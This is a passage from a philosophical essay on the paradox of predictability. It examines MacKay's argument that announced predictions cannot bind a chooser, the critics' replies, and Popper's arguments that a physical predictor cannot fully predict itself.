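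In special relativity the obstacle is the speed of light. Suppose a machine on Earth has to predict at noon what the box will do at 12:05. Light from the sun takes about eight minutes to arrive, so a solar flare at 11:57 could affect the box at 12:05, but nobody on Earth could have any sign of it at noon. Ismael argues that the problem is more than a delay in the news. In relativity there is no objective fact about whether the distant flare happens before or after noon on Earth, so she denies that it is already fixed at noon. In her view, a machine that knew the total state would in effect have information from the future.

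This is a good reason to doubt that determinism guarantees a natural oracle, but we don't need it to explain the box. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we can resolve the paradox without denying that natural oracles are possible. They compare the paradox to telling someone, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you have heard this, you will choose not to." This is incoherent whether or not the speaker is an oracle and whether or not determinism is true. An oracle that was always right could exist, as long as it never had to announce its prediction to a working box.

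Ismael's own explanation is similar. Even a predictor with complete information about the past cannot tell what the box will do without knowing what the box will hear, which is the prediction it has yet to make. The past can affect the flash only through that prediction. She calls this *interference*. It matters in elections and on the stock market, where people act on each other's predictions.

Interference can also make an answer true. Suppose someone asks a computer whether it will answer "no". Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. If the question is instead whether it will answer "yes", both answers would be correct. No evidence could favour one over the other, so the computer can give whichever has better effects.

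Ismael thinks that decisions resemble these self-fulfilling answers. If Ana answers the question "What will I decide?" by deciding, she can't be wrong about what she has decided. Joyce similarly holds that a belief about one's own decision can make itself true. But Ana is guaranteed to be right only if she answers by deciding. If she comes to believe that she will accept because her sister is usually right, she may still decline, and her belief would then be false. The comparison explains why a person needs no evidence to know what she has just decided, but not how she could know her decision before making it.

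### Does the paradox refute determinism?

In a 2025 preprint, *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács argues that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism", by which she means the doctrine that someone could in principle calculate every event in advance, to any desired precision. She recognises that this is a much stronger claim than determinism. If the predictor has to be part of the universe and announce its predictions, the box with two lights is enough to refute the doctrine.

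The box is still compatible with determinism. Every announcement fails because the box follows deterministic rules, and if its wiring sometimes failed at random, a prediction might come true. Rummens and Cuypers assume throughout that the laws determine both the slip and the vote. Takács cares about the stronger doctrine because she thinks an action is free only if nobody could have calculated it in advance. If the man who mends his neighbour's shed acts freely in doing what anyone would have expected, he is a counterexample to that requirement.

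Takács also criticises Rummens and Cuypers for overlooking people who predict themselves. In her example, adapted from MacKay, a computer has the laws, L, and a complete description, S, of Peter's brain and surroundings. It deduces from L and S that Peter will make a certain decision, P, and displays this on a monitor. Reading the monitor changes Peter's brain, so S is now out of date, and Takács concludes that he will make a different decision, P′. Correcting the display starts a regress like the one Oldenquist described, so in her view Peter can never know his decision before he makes it.

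But a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If he is going to order coffee whatever the monitor displays, then P′ is the same as P, and he can read a correct prediction before he orders. Takács needs to show that reading the prediction must alter what Peter does, but she shows only that it might.

The deduction also has a problem. If L and S together imply P, they still imply it when we add the fact that Peter reads the monitor. If he reads the monitor and then does something else, L and S did not imply P, because S left out the monitor and its effect on him. A full description of Peter, the computer and the monitor would imply what he does after reading the display. But the computer can display a prediction that comes true only if Peter's response function has a fixed point.

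## MacKay's argument that predictions bind onlookers but not the chooser

If Peter is going to order coffee whatever he reads, a monitor can show him a correct prediction that he will. Donald MacKay, from whom Takács adapted the example, nevertheless thought that choosers are never mistaken when they reject a prediction of their own choice, even if physics fixes the choice and onlookers have calculated it correctly.

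MacKay gave his argument in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), and again in *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe* (1967) and *The Logical Indeterminateness of Human Choices* (1973). His target was what he called the stock argument against free will. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (Norman 2004) sets it out. If physics determines everything in Ana's brain, and her decisions follow from what happens there, then an observer who knew enough about her brain could be certain of her decision before she made it. Her impression of freedom would be an illusion, which she has only because she doesn't know the truth. MacKay granted the premises for the sake of argument but denied that Ana is ignorant of any truth about her decision.

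### A scanner that displays beliefs

The argument grew out of a thought experiment that MacKay described in about 1952 to the Ratio Club, a group of scientists, including Alan Turing, who met in London to discuss the brain. In it, a scanner displays whatever Ana is seeing, and she looks at its screen. What she sees there changes the display, which changes what she sees, like the feedback between a microphone and its own loudspeaker.

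The scanner could avoid this by describing in words what she sees. But if it describes what she *believes*, and she believes the description, it has to add that she believes it. If she believes that too, it has to add that as well, and it can never finish. This problem doesn't arise if only an onlooker can see the screen.

### Both halves of the argument

Suppose that a brain scientist has a complete description, D, of the part of Ana's brain that embodies her beliefs. From D, her surroundings and the laws of physics, he calculates that she will accept the job. He keeps all this to himself. MacKay's argument then begins as follows:

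1. D is correct, and in the state it describes, Ana does not believe D.
2. Any change in what Ana believes involves a change in the part of her brain that D describes.
3. So if she came to believe D, it would be out of date.
4. So she would be wrong to believe D, although the scientist is right to.

The second step relies on MacKay's view that mental and physical activity are two aspects of one thing, as a ship's signal is both a series of flashes and a message. Someone who thinks Ana's beliefs could change while her brain stayed the same would reject this step.

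The scientist might try to allow for the effect of telling her. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) agrees that the scientist could do this for her breathing. Reading about her breathing may excite her and make her breathe faster, but the scientist can look for a figure that will be correct once she has read it. MacKay thinks the scientist could not do the same for her beliefs, because her brain would already have to be in the state that the description was going to produce. This overlooks the possibility that the scientist could try to describe her brain as it will be *after* she has read the description.

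MacKay had a better answer, which is easy to overlook. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, explains that MacKay was willing to suppose that the scientist could make the adjustment. The argument then continues:

5. Let D* be a description adjusted so that it is correct if Ana believes it.
6. D* describes Ana as believing D*, so it would be incorrect if she rejected it.
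7. So she would be right to believe D*, but she would not be wrong to reject it.

MacKay concluded that no such description has an "unconditional claim" to Ana's assent, where having such a claim means that she would be right to believe it and wrong to reject it. More exactly, a prediction binds Ana if it would be correct whether or not she believed it. "The sun will set at 5:41" binds her, because the sun will set then whatever she thinks. D is correct only if she doesn't believe it, and D* only if she does, so neither binds her. But D binds the scientist's colleagues, because their private beliefs about D don't change Ana's brain.

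A shorter proof, which Norman calls the condensed version, reaches this result without mentioning determinism or the brain. A complete description of Ana's beliefs must include whether she believes that same description. If it includes that she does, it is incorrect when she doesn't, and if it includes that she doesn't, it is incorrect when she does. So no complete description of her beliefs can bind her.

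The same is true of a suitcase. A slip of paper that reads "This suitcase is empty" may be correct until someone puts it in the suitcase. A slip that reads "This suitcase contains one slip of paper and nothing else" may be correct only once it is inside. No slip that lists the suitcase's whole contents can be correct both inside and outside, but a slip that reads "This suitcase is brown" can be.

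### From her beliefs to her choice

MacKay wanted a conclusion about Ana's choice, not just about her beliefs. But "Ana will accept" doesn't mention her beliefs, so it might be correct whether or not she believes it, like the slip about the suitcase's colour.

MacKay thought otherwise because the scientist calculated Ana's choice from D. If Ana hears the prediction, D no longer describes her, so the calculation no longer applies. In his article about porridge and prunes, MacKay writes that a prediction loses its "scientific validity" when someone offers it to the chooser, whether she goes along with it or contradicts it. But a prediction can lose its evidence and still be true, because many different states of Ana's brain might lead her to accept the job.

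The philosopher C. J. F. Williams made a related point in an exchange with MacKay in 1960 and 1961. The scientist's data include the fact that Ana hasn't heard the prediction, so telling her makes the data out of date. If an astrologer could read her decision in the stars, telling her would not make the astrologer's data out of date. So the obstacle comes from how the scientist reached the prediction, not from its content.

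Coghill (2023) reports in *Behind the eye* that MacKay, answering questions about his argument in 1986, appealed to the energy that any communication requires. As Coghill notes, this applies to every remark made to Ana, including remarks about the weather. A comment on the weather would also put D out of date, since D is a complete description, but nobody would expect it to change her mind about the job. To show that a prediction doesn't bind her, MacKay needs it to affect what she does, not just her brain.

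We can use the four response functions to see when it does. Here they give what Ana does if she *believes* she will accept, and what she does if she believes she will decline. If she rejects one prediction, she believes the other.

| Response function | Is "Ana will accept" correct if she believes it? | Is it correct if she rejects it? | Prediction that binds her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | Yes | Yes | "Ana will accept" |
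| Always decline | No | No | "Ana will decline" |
| Comply | Yes | No | None |
| Defy | No | Yes | None |

MacKay's conclusion is true of Ana if she complies or defies. If she defies, a prediction is like D, and if she complies, it is like D*. But if she would accept regardless of what she believed, "Ana will accept" binds her just as it binds her sister. Coghill's breakfast order in hotels is probably an example. Someone who examined his brain beforehand could tell him that he would have the full English without beans, and he would believe it and be right. Presumably he would leave out the beans even if he doubted the prediction.

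With more options, a prediction binds Ana only if she would do the same thing whichever prediction she believed. That is true of 2 of the 4 response functions for two options, but only 3 of the 27 for three. If she might also suspend judgment, the prediction must be correct in that case too. However, when a choice matters to people, it is probably common that they would act the same way whichever prediction they believed, so these few functions may describe many decisions.

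### A prediction with a better basis

MacKay might answer that even a steady Ana has no good grounds for believing the prediction. In a 1978 reply that Norman quotes, MacKay says the real test is whether a prediction's rational basis "would be equally sound whether or not I believed it". The scientist's calculation fails this test because it assumes Ana doesn't know about it.

But the scientist can give her a better calculation. Suppose that D was correct at noon, before she heard anything. MacKay accepted that a person can be right to believe a description of a past state of her brain. Starting from D, the scientist works out that Ana will accept no matter what she then reads about herself or how she reacts to it, so she will accept. Ana can check this reasoning, which is sound whether she believes or rejects it. The scientist doesn't need to know how she will react, and so also avoids the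 regress of adjusting the prediction for her reaction, then for her reaction to the adjusted prediction, and so on.

MacKay could instead say that such an acceptance isn't a real choice. In the porridge article, he defines a voluntary action as one that nobody can validly predict to the person who is going to do it. Steady Ana's acceptance would then be involuntary, like a sneeze. But a sneeze comes whatever she decides, whereas she will accept only because she decides to. She would decline if the firm halved the pay, so her choice depends on her reasons even though it doesn't depend on what she hears about it.

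The definition also counts some involuntary actions as voluntary. Suppose Ana blushes if and only if she believes she is about to. "You are about to blush" is then correct only if she believes it, so it doesn't bind her, and neither does "You are not about to blush". By MacKay's test her blush is voluntary, even though she would very much like to be able to stop it.

MacKay also claimed, as a matter of everyday experience, that a prediction of a voluntary action is "merely an invitation to choose how to act". Hearing her sister's forecast may well prompt Ana to think again, but she can still reach the same answer.

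### If she cannot help believing it

William Hasker, a philosopher who thinks determinism is incompatible with freedom, defended the possibility of adjusted predictions in *MacKay on Being a Responsible Mechanism* (1978). The scientist first makes a prediction without accounting for its effect on Ana. He then works out how she would react to hearing it, corrects it, and repeats the process with each corrected version. Hasker thought the corrections would eventually become too small to matter.

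For a choice with two options, this depends on Ana's response function. If she always accepts, the prediction settles on "accept" after at most one correction. If she complies with the prediction, whatever the scientist first predicts will do. If she defies it, he alternates between "accept" and "decline" forever. Norman suggests that MacKay would have replied that nerve cells fire partly at random, so even a tiny correction might matter. Someone who has granted determinism for the sake of argument cannot use this reply, but could say that small differences can grow into large ones even in a deterministic brain.

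Hasker had a more serious objection. Suppose that Ana complies, and that the scientist has calculated that she will *believe* his prediction when she hears it. MacKay points out that the prediction would be false if she rejected it, but in a deterministic world the state of her brain makes it impossible for her to reject it. MacKay replied that a prediction that would be false if she rejected it has no unconditional claim on her, whether or not she can reject it.

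MacKay is right that the prediction doesn't bind Ana, but Hasker's case shows that this is of little use to her. Coghill raises a similar case and distinguishes what a person would be correct to believe from what she is able to believe. He also reads MacKay's definition of freedom as requiring that the chooser would be able to falsify any prediction if she knew it. Ana cannot help believing the prediction and will comply with it once she does, so she does not seem able to falsify it. A compatibilist, who thinks that freedom is possible in a deterministic world, might reply that she is able to falsify it because she would do so if she chose to. But this reply relies on an account of ability that MacKay's argument does not supply.

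### Whether truth depends on the believer

In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay says that the truth is something anyone would be right to believe. Since Ana would be wrong to believe D, he concludes that D is not true. It is "valid" only for people who keep it from her. He compares this to Einstein's theory of relativity, in which some descriptions depend on the observer's point of view.

Williams objected that if it is true for anybody that Ana will accept, it is true for everybody, including people who cannot say so. He compared predictions of a choice with statements such as "Ana is mistaken in thinking that the firm is solvent." Ana cannot believe this without contradicting herself, but it may still be true. MacKay replied that he accepted this principle and was applying it in reverse, since a statement that is demonstrably untrue for Ana cannot be true for everyone. He also thought the cases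 differed because Ana can later admit she was at fault if she is mistaken about the firm, but nobody is at fault when she and an onlooker have to believe different things about her choice.

This reply confuses being untrue with becoming untrue. "Ana has never thought about Peru" may be true today, and her friends may be right to believe it. If one of them tells her, it stops being true. Until then it was true for everyone, including Ana, so there are truths that a particular person cannot correctly believe, though others can. Similarly, there can be truths about a formal system of proof that can only be proved from outside it.

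MacKay can reach his conclusion without his definition of truth. The same prediction can bind one person and not another without its truth varying between them. Everyone can agree that D is true while Ana knows nothing about it, that the scientist is right to believe it, and that it would become false if Ana believed it. Norman defends MacKay similarly, by distinguishing relativity from relativism. A detached third person would be right to think that the scientist and Ana should believe different things, and this is not a matter of opinion.

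In *Freedom and Predictability* (1971), John Watkins proposed a way to make such predictions true for everyone, including the chooser. Instead of "Ana will accept", onlookers should say something like "Provided she doesn't hear of this, Ana will accept", which Ana can believe without making it false. MacKay answered in *Choice in a Mechanistic Universe* (1971) that no such conditions could settle in advance whether the unconditional prediction is true for Ana. It remains indeterminate for her until she makes up her mind.

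Watkins is right that his statement is true for everyone, but MacKay is right that Ana can't learn from it what to expect, because its condition no longer holds once she has heard it. MacKay is wrong, however, that she couldn't learn this from any set of conditional statements. The scientist can add "If she hears it and believes it, she will accept" and "If she hears it and doesn't believe it, she will accept." If all three statements are true, they imply unconditionally that she will accept.

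In the same reply, MacKay conceded that the chooser has no reason to deny that distant observers are correct to believe some prediction of her choice. He added that she would be deluding herself if she thought she could falsify their secret expectations. So Ana can know that a correct prediction exists without knowing which choice it predicts. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, holds that if such predictions are objectively true, her lack of knowledge is ordinary ignorance. That seems right, even if Ana is a defier and can't learn her choice by reading the prediction, because she would then make it false. A patient in dreamless sleep can't learn that she is asleep, but her being asleep is still a fact she doesn't know.

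### A machine that satisfies the argument

Adolf Grünbaum also criticized MacKay's argument in 1971, as did P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans in *Free Will in a Mechanistic Universe?* (1970) and a second article in 1972. Like MacKay, Landsberg and Evans wrote in terms of the chooser's brain states. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Landsberg and Evans also noted that one could easily program a computer to defy predictions.

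No single prediction of this computer's output would be correct regardless of which prediction the computer was given. The same is true of a computer that prints whatever prediction it is given, like a person who complies with a prediction. Both computers have the property that MacKay attributed to human choosers, but neither is free in any interesting sense.

MacKay faced this difficulty as early as 1960. After the talk that became *Man as a Mechanism*, a Major Hume asked him whether a computer program could reproduce the situation. MacKay agreed it could reproduce the logic, but said a computer handles only symbols that stand for beliefs, so the question of what is true for the computer doesn't arise. He added, "It is persons who believe, and not their brains".

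This reply may save his claim that only persons have choices of the relevant kind, but it gives up the link with freedom. If the logic is the same in both cases, Ana differs from the computer in having beliefs. The fact that predictions don't bind her doesn't distinguish her from it, since they don't bind the computer's output either.

Hume had also asked about a scientist who deceives his subject. The scientist calculates that if he predicts porridge, the man will choose prunes out of contrariness, so he secretly writes down "prunes" and tells the man "porridge". MacKay replied that the scientist can't claim that the man ought to believe what he was told. The secret prediction would also lose its validity if the scientist showed it to the man. Both points are correct if the man defies every prediction. But the scientist has still predicted what the man would choose, and even caused it, so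 the man can be manipulated even though no prediction binds him.

### What follows about freedom

MacKay's test does separate people from some objects. In a published discussion, someone compared his view of freedom to the idea that a falling stone, if it could think, would believe it was falling of its own free will. MacKay rejected the comparison because he held that the chooser is not mistaken. Norman comments that the stone probably would be. By MacKay's test, a prediction that the stone will hit the ground binds it, because it will land whatever it believes. But the test also groups steady Ana with the stone, and the defiant computer with other people.

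In a second paper in 1978, Hasker argued that the test is empty. As he understood MacKay, Ana is free if there cannot be a prediction of her behaviour that would be correct whether or not she believed it. But MacKay's argument makes the idea of such a prediction self-contradictory. Saying that none is possible is then a tautology, a statement true just because of what its words mean. Only tautologies follow from a tautology, so it cannot establish that Ana is free, which is not a tautology.

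Hasker's objection succeeds against the claim about complete descriptions of Ana's beliefs because, as the condensed version shows, the word "complete" already implies that no such description binds her. The objection fails against the claim about her choices, which isn't a tautology, since it is true of some choosers and false of others. MacKay therefore had a choice between a claim that is always true but has no bearing on freedom and a claim about choices that is sometimes false.

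Coghill objects instead that MacKay confuses two claims about necessity when he treats Ana's accepting as inevitable for the scientist but not for her. Let B be the state of Ana's brain and A her accepting. Determinism, Coghill says, makes it necessary that *if* B, then A, written □(B → A), with □ for "necessarily". It does not follow that A itself is necessary whenever B is the case, written B → □A. Only the conditional is inevitable, and Ana has as much reason to believe it as anyone.

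The accusation may be unfair, because by "inevitable" MacKay usually seems to mean "correct whether or not the person believes it". His example of something with an unconditional claim on everyone was the time of sunset. Coghill objects that the time of sunset depends on many conditions, such as location, but the only condition that matters to MacKay's argument is what the hearer believes.

Coghill then repairs the argument with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. In one world the scientist keeps quiet, B is the case, and Ana accepts. In another he tells her what he has found, so B is not the case and nothing follows from "if B, then A". Coghill concludes that both accepting and declining are possible for her. He regards this as a way to combine determinism with the freedom to do otherwise.

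But in the second world Ana's brain is in a different state, B′. If that world is also deterministic, B′ and her surroundings together determine what she does, so her future isn't open just because B doesn't determine it. Coghill also accepts that Ana's choice is determined in the world where nobody tells her anything. Since hardly anyone ever receives a calculated prediction of a choice, the repaired argument would make almost no actual choices open.

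Fink rejects MacKay's argument outright because he thinks a scientist could find a prediction that already includes the effects of telling the chooser. He compares this to classical mechanics, where one can calculate how much a measurement will disturb the thing measured. He admits that this is an intuition and could be wrong. It is wrong about a defier, because no prediction announced to her would be correct. When a correct announcement does exist, MacKay can reply that it may be correct only if the chooser believes it. To refute MacKay's conclusion about a particular choice, Fink needs a prediction that would be correct even if the chooser rejected it.

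Fink thinks freedom depends on the chooser not yet knowing what she will decide. He allows that she might learn the prediction and still deliberate, by turning to other thoughts and taking up her reasons again when the prediction is no longer on her mind. He calls this stream of thought "a little schizophrenic". Her case resembles that of Kapitan's Mr. Hawkins, who deliberates about golf while his plan to go bowling has slipped his mind. MacKay's argument doesn't rule out the harder case of a person who keeps the prediction in mind while she weighs her reasons, like the woman who is considering adoption. If a prediction would be correct whatever she believed, she could be right to believe it before she decided.

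MacKay did not always rest freedom on this argument. Replying to critics in 1953, he said that unpredictability was not the proper solution to the problem of free will and mattered less than other tests of responsibility. He also thought that randomness in the brain would weaken a person's claim to her choices. In the porridge article, he argues that a close connection between a choice and the brain state before it helps show that the person who chooses is the one who weighed the pros and cons.

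In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay says that instead of the scientist's description, Ana would be right to believe that she has a decision to make, that nobody will make it unless she does, and that she will be responsible for how she makes it. The first two beliefs are true even if she is steady and the prediction that she will accept binds her. They are also true in a deterministic world, because her decision is one of the causes of what happens, so she would be right to hold them even without MacKay's argument. The third belief depends on what responsibility requires. People who think that nobody is responsible for a choice fixed by the distant past will not be persuaded by the fact that Ana could have defied a prediction if someone had given it to her.

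## Popper's argument that a predicting machine cannot predict itself

Takács treats MacKay's argument as applying to human beings an idea Karl Popper published in 1950, that a physical machine cannot predict its own future. Popper gave three arguments for this idea in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* and returned to it in *The Open Universe*, a book he wrote in the 1950s but did not publish until 1982. His former student Agassi (2022) says in *Versions of Determinism* that Popper's motives were mainly moral and political. Popper thought a scientific-sounding determinism led people to believe that history runs on a fixed course, and he blamed that belief for a good deal of political wrongdoing.

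### Laplace's demon inside the world

No experiment could test whether Laplace's all-calculating intelligence could predict the future, because it needs unlimited information and infinitely exact measurements. Baczyński (1999), in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, explains that Popper replaced this intelligence with a *predictor*, a physical machine that obeys the laws of nature, measures with limited precision and works inside the system whose future it calculates. Its task might be to predict the speed of a certain particle at noon tomorrow to three decimal places.

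*"Scientific" determinism*, in its 1982 version, is the doctrine that someone inside any closed physical system can predict its state at any future time, to any stated precision, by deduction from laws and measurements. Popper added the principle of accountability, which requires that we be able to calculate beforehand how precise the measurements need to be. Otherwise a determinist could excuse every failed forecast by saying that the data were not good enough. The physicist Mendel Sachs objected that human limitations prevent physics from ever meeting this condition. Baczyński thinks the definition survives this objection, since the condition is there to make the doctrine testable.

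The weaker claim that the future is fixed doesn't imply that anyone inside the world can predict it. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books in 1983, compared a fixed future to a film whose later frames already exist. Popper accepted that nobody can refute this view, and argued only that science doesn't support it.

One of Popper's reasons concerns measurement rather than self-prediction. He cited a result of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to show that tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones, so the question of how precise the measurements need to be may have no answer. His arguments about self-prediction would still apply if every measurement were perfect.

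### A machine that describes itself

Suppose a machine starts calculating at nine o'clock what it will be doing at noon. It first describes the present state of everything relevant, including itself. But writing the description is one of the things it is doing, so the description has to cover that too. Recording its first thousand steps takes further steps, which it must then record. The machine is like the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, who spends a year writing about the first day of his life and so has more left to write than when he began.

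The argument depends on the premise that a machine needs a complete and current description of its activity before it can predict any of it. But a description of an activity can be much shorter than the activity. A machine that is going to repeat one operation for three hours can describe that work in a sentence. A program can also contain a full description of its own code, so self-description is not impossible in general.

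Another of Popper's 1950 arguments, as Rummens and Cuypers summarise it, is that a predictor has too little information about itself to make accurate predictions. If a machine's memory consists of eight switches, it has 2⁸ = 256 possible states. Recording which state it is in takes all eight switches, so no room remains for the laws, the surroundings or the calculation. Adding switches doesn't help, because a memory of n switches needs n switches to record its state. Storing a new fact about itself also changes the machine's state, and MacKay made the same point about Ana's brain and the description D. Maynard Smith rejected Laplace's claim on similar grounds, arguing that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold all the information about it.

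However, old information may be enough. In a deterministic system, the state at nine fixes the state at noon, so a record of the state at nine is still useful at ten. Many predictions also need only part of the record. If the machine is wired so that all 256 states lead to a red light at noon, it can predict the red light without knowing which state it is in. The argument therefore casts doubt only on predictions that depend on every detail of the machine.

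Rummens and Cuypers set both of these arguments aside because they concern limits on what a predictor can measure and store, and Rummens and Cuypers want to know whether a predictor without such limits could still fail. If a memory had infinitely many switches, the counting problem would disappear, because switch 2i could store a copy of switch i's setting for every i, and the whole record would fit, including the record of the record. No physical machine has such a memory, so Popper can fairly say that the limits matter to a doctrine about physical predictors. But they are limits on the size of machines, and they would affect the prediction of any sufficiently large system, whether or not it included the predictor.

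### The Gödel question

Popper's remaining argument from 1950 uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take any set of axioms that is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to list. Gödel showed that some true statements of arithmetic do not follow from these axioms, and one of them in effect states that the axioms are consistent. Popper applied this to a predictor's stock of information. Filled out a little, the argument that Rummens and Cuypers report runs as follows:

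1. At noon someone will ask the predictor whether the information it then holds is consistent.
2. If the information is consistent, the predictor cannot deduce that it is.
3. At nine, the predictor cannot deduce whether it will be able to answer at noon.
4. Whether a machine produces an answer is a physical event.
5. So the predictor cannot predict one of the physical events in its own future.

The third step is the least obvious, but there is a reason for it. Everything follows from inconsistent information, including the statement "This information is consistent". So if the predictor could prove that it would never deduce that statement, it would have proved that its information was consistent, and Gödel's theorem excludes this. (The reasoning assumes that the predictor doesn't have stronger axioms at nine than at noon.)

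Rummens and Cuypers reply that the predictor does not have to answer the question. We can build a better machine that prints an error message whenever anyone asks it about mathematics. Printing the message is a physical event like any other, and the machine can easily predict it at nine.

A defender of Popper might object that such a machine is no longer a proper predictor. Takács quotes *The Open Universe*, which defines a predictor as something physical that knows all the laws of physics, can perform every relevant calculation in mathematics and logic, and is part of the system it predicts. But the machine may still be able to do all the mathematics it needs to predict physical events, and scientific determinism does not require it to answer any other mathematical questions.

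The deadline is also a problem, because Gödel's theorem concerns what a machine could prove with unlimited time. Between nine and noon the predictor can take only a finite number of steps, so a faster machine could run a copy of it to find out whether it prints an answer in that time. If the predictor can't run through its own next three hours before noon, the reason is its speed, not Gödel's theorem. Later writers have looked for firmer links between logic and physics. Svozil (2007), for example, derives limits on physical prediction from problems that no algorithm can solve in every case.

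Rummens and Cuypers find all three of Popper's 1950 arguments interesting but not fully convincing, and they cite a passage near the end of his paper in which he seems to admit this. That may be why he returned to the subject at greater length.

### Drawing a room from inside it

In *The Open Universe*, Popper describes a man drawing a plan of the room he is sitting in. The plan is also in the room, so each line he draws changes what the plan has to show. He can add the line he has just drawn, but doing so creates another line that the plan doesn't yet show. Popper compares science to this plan because scientists try to describe everything, which includes their own act of describing.

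The comparison works only if the plan always omits a last stroke that matters. Whether the stroke matters depends on how precise the plan has to be. Suppose the room is 5 metres wide and the scale is 1:100. The plan is then 5 centimetres wide, and its picture of itself is half a millimetre wide, about the thickness of a pen line. The next picture would be 0.005 millimetres wide, too small for anyone to draw. So the plan can be complete as far as the pen's precision allows.

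He can also account for his moving hand by drawing it at rest beside the finished plan and then resting it there. The plan is wrong while he is working on it, but it correctly predicts how the room will look when he stops, so he has found a fixed point in the earlier sense.

Popper could answer that, under scientific determinism, predictions must be possible at any precision we ask for, and that a coarse plan may leave out something important. If the room contains a notebook in which the man writes predictions, a plan that shows the notebook as a small rectangle doesn't show what he will write, and a single digit might decide what he does next. Baczyński reports that Popper concluded that a predictor inside a system can succeed only at a precision at which its own interaction with its surroundings doesn't matter.

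This conclusion is weaker than "no machine can predict itself". Under it, a machine could still predict much about its future, provided that what it predicts doesn't depend on the fine detail of its own calculations.

### Tomorrow's knowledge

Popper had another argument, which applies to whole societies as well as to machines:

1. What people come to know strongly affects what happens.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will first come to know later.
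3. So nobody can predict by scientific methods the events that such knowledge affects.

Agassi traces the second premise to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that if we knew our future predictions now, they would no longer be in the future. Agassi illustrates the argument with Karl Marx, who knew that larger steam engines are more efficient and inferred that big firms would drive out small ones and that the middle class would disappear. Soon after Marx died, electric motors allowed small workshops to buy power from a supplier, and a new class of small manufacturers emerged. Marx could not have allowed for this without knowing about an application of electricity that did not yet exist.

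The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Part of that premise has a short proof if we use "know" in the strict sense, in which nobody can know something false. Suppose I know today that tomorrow I will know that a certain theory, T, is true. Then T is true, and because I can work that out today, I already know T today. I therefore can't know in advance that I will learn T tomorrow, since I can't learn what I already know.

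However, Baczyński reports that by the growth of knowledge Popper meant the acceptance of theories that people now reject or haven't heard of. The proof fails for acceptance, because people accept false theories. Suppose a student is about to attend a weekend retreat and knows that everyone who attends comes home believing its leader's doctrine. She thinks the doctrine is nonsense, but on Friday she can reasonably predict that she will believe it on Monday. Popper might exclude her case because she gains no knowledge, but what she does on Monday will depend on what she then believes, whether or not it is true.

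People can also predict that someone will discover something without knowing what. An engineer who expects batteries to become much cheaper over the next decade may not know which chemistry will make them so, but her forecast may still be good enough for planning a factory. The growth-of-knowledge argument is strongest where the outcome depends on what is discovered, as it did for Marx, and weakest where many possible discoveries would have much the same effect.

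Popper concluded only that people inside the world cannot calculate their discoveries in advance. He did not infer that discoveries have no causes, as did the argument that *Fatalism and Deliberation* compared with Ginet's.

### From self-prediction to an open future

To refute scientific determinism, Popper also had to show that a predictor's inability to predict itself limits what it can predict about events outside it. As Baczyński sets out the reasoning, a predictor that cannot predict its own states cannot predict how it will act on its surroundings, and so cannot predict the changes its actions will cause there. But scientific determinism requires that someone inside a closed system can predict everything in it to any stated precision, so the doctrine is false.

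This reasoning works only if the predictor affects its surroundings considerably, and in ways that depend on what it calculates. A computer that draws 500 watts whatever it is working on warms a room by the same amount whether it predicts rain or sunshine, so it can predict the temperature without predicting itself. But if someone opens a window when the computer predicts sunshine, the computer has to know its own forecast to predict the temperature. Popper thought that once another system acquires information about the predictor, that system's behaviour depends on the predictor's. Takács infers that the two then form a single system, and that the predictor has to predict itself.

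A second machine might be able to predict the first machine's predictions even if the first can't. Agassi replies that the two together make up one larger predictor, which can't predict itself either. Agassi is right that every predictor or team of predictors will fail to predict some event. But, as with Scriven's contrary chooser, it doesn't follow that there is a single event that every predictor fails to predict. Rummens and Cuypers get this stronger result by requiring the predictor to announce its forecast to a voter who defies it.

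The most direct objection to reading Popper's result as a proof of indeterminism comes from W. B. Gallie, who argued that the result does not affect whether the future is fixed. If a full enough description of a system implies that an event will occur, the event was determined, even if no one had the description or finished the calculation until afterward. Ana's acceptance on Friday might follow from the state of the world on Tuesday even though no machine could have derived it before Saturday.

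Popper largely agreed. He had aimed his argument at scientific determinism, and he considered Gallie's version impossible to refute. But he thought his argument still weakened the case for it. People believe that everything is determined partly because astronomers and engineers predict so well, and they suppose that predictions could keep improving without limit. If no predictor can improve without limit, this success is no longer evidence for determinism about everything. Takács attributes to Popper the larger conclusion that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. Popper did believe this, but the impossibility of self-prediction doesn't establish it.

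The philosopher Anthony O'Hear questioned whether Popper's argument refutes even scientific determinism. In his view, the difficulties Popper raises all come from attempts to state what we ourselves know or will know. They don't affect predictions about planets, particles or other people. A determinist who never supposed that a machine could perform every task can exclude the prediction of one's own knowledge and keep the rest of the doctrine. Baczyński finds this persuasive and suspects Popper could escape almost any criticism by answering that he had meant some other kind of determinism.

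O'Hear is right that a determinist can retreat in this way. But knowledge about knowledge is not a small exception if science shapes what people do, as in Agassi's example of the electric motor. A scientific determinist who excludes it must also exclude whatever depends on it, which may include much of economics and politics. That would have satisfied Popper, whose main opponents claimed to know where history was going.

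Agassi objects that, by Popper's own standard, a scientific theory must be consistent and must conflict with some possible observation. If Popper did find a contradiction in scientific determinism, as he claimed, then the doctrine was never scientific, and he showed it to be impossible without any experiment. He also chose only one of the ways to make precise the vague thesis that everything has a cause. Agassi illustrates this with mermaids. No search can refute the claim that a mermaid exists somewhere, but anyone can check whether there is one in the local aquarium, and finding none there doesn't settle whether there are any elsewhere. Similarly, someone could list all the forces in nature, claim that the list is complete, and have a deterministic theory that experiments might refute. Popper's argument about predictors would not apply to that theory unless the theory also implied that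 a machine could calculate everything from within.

### What a chooser may fail to foresee

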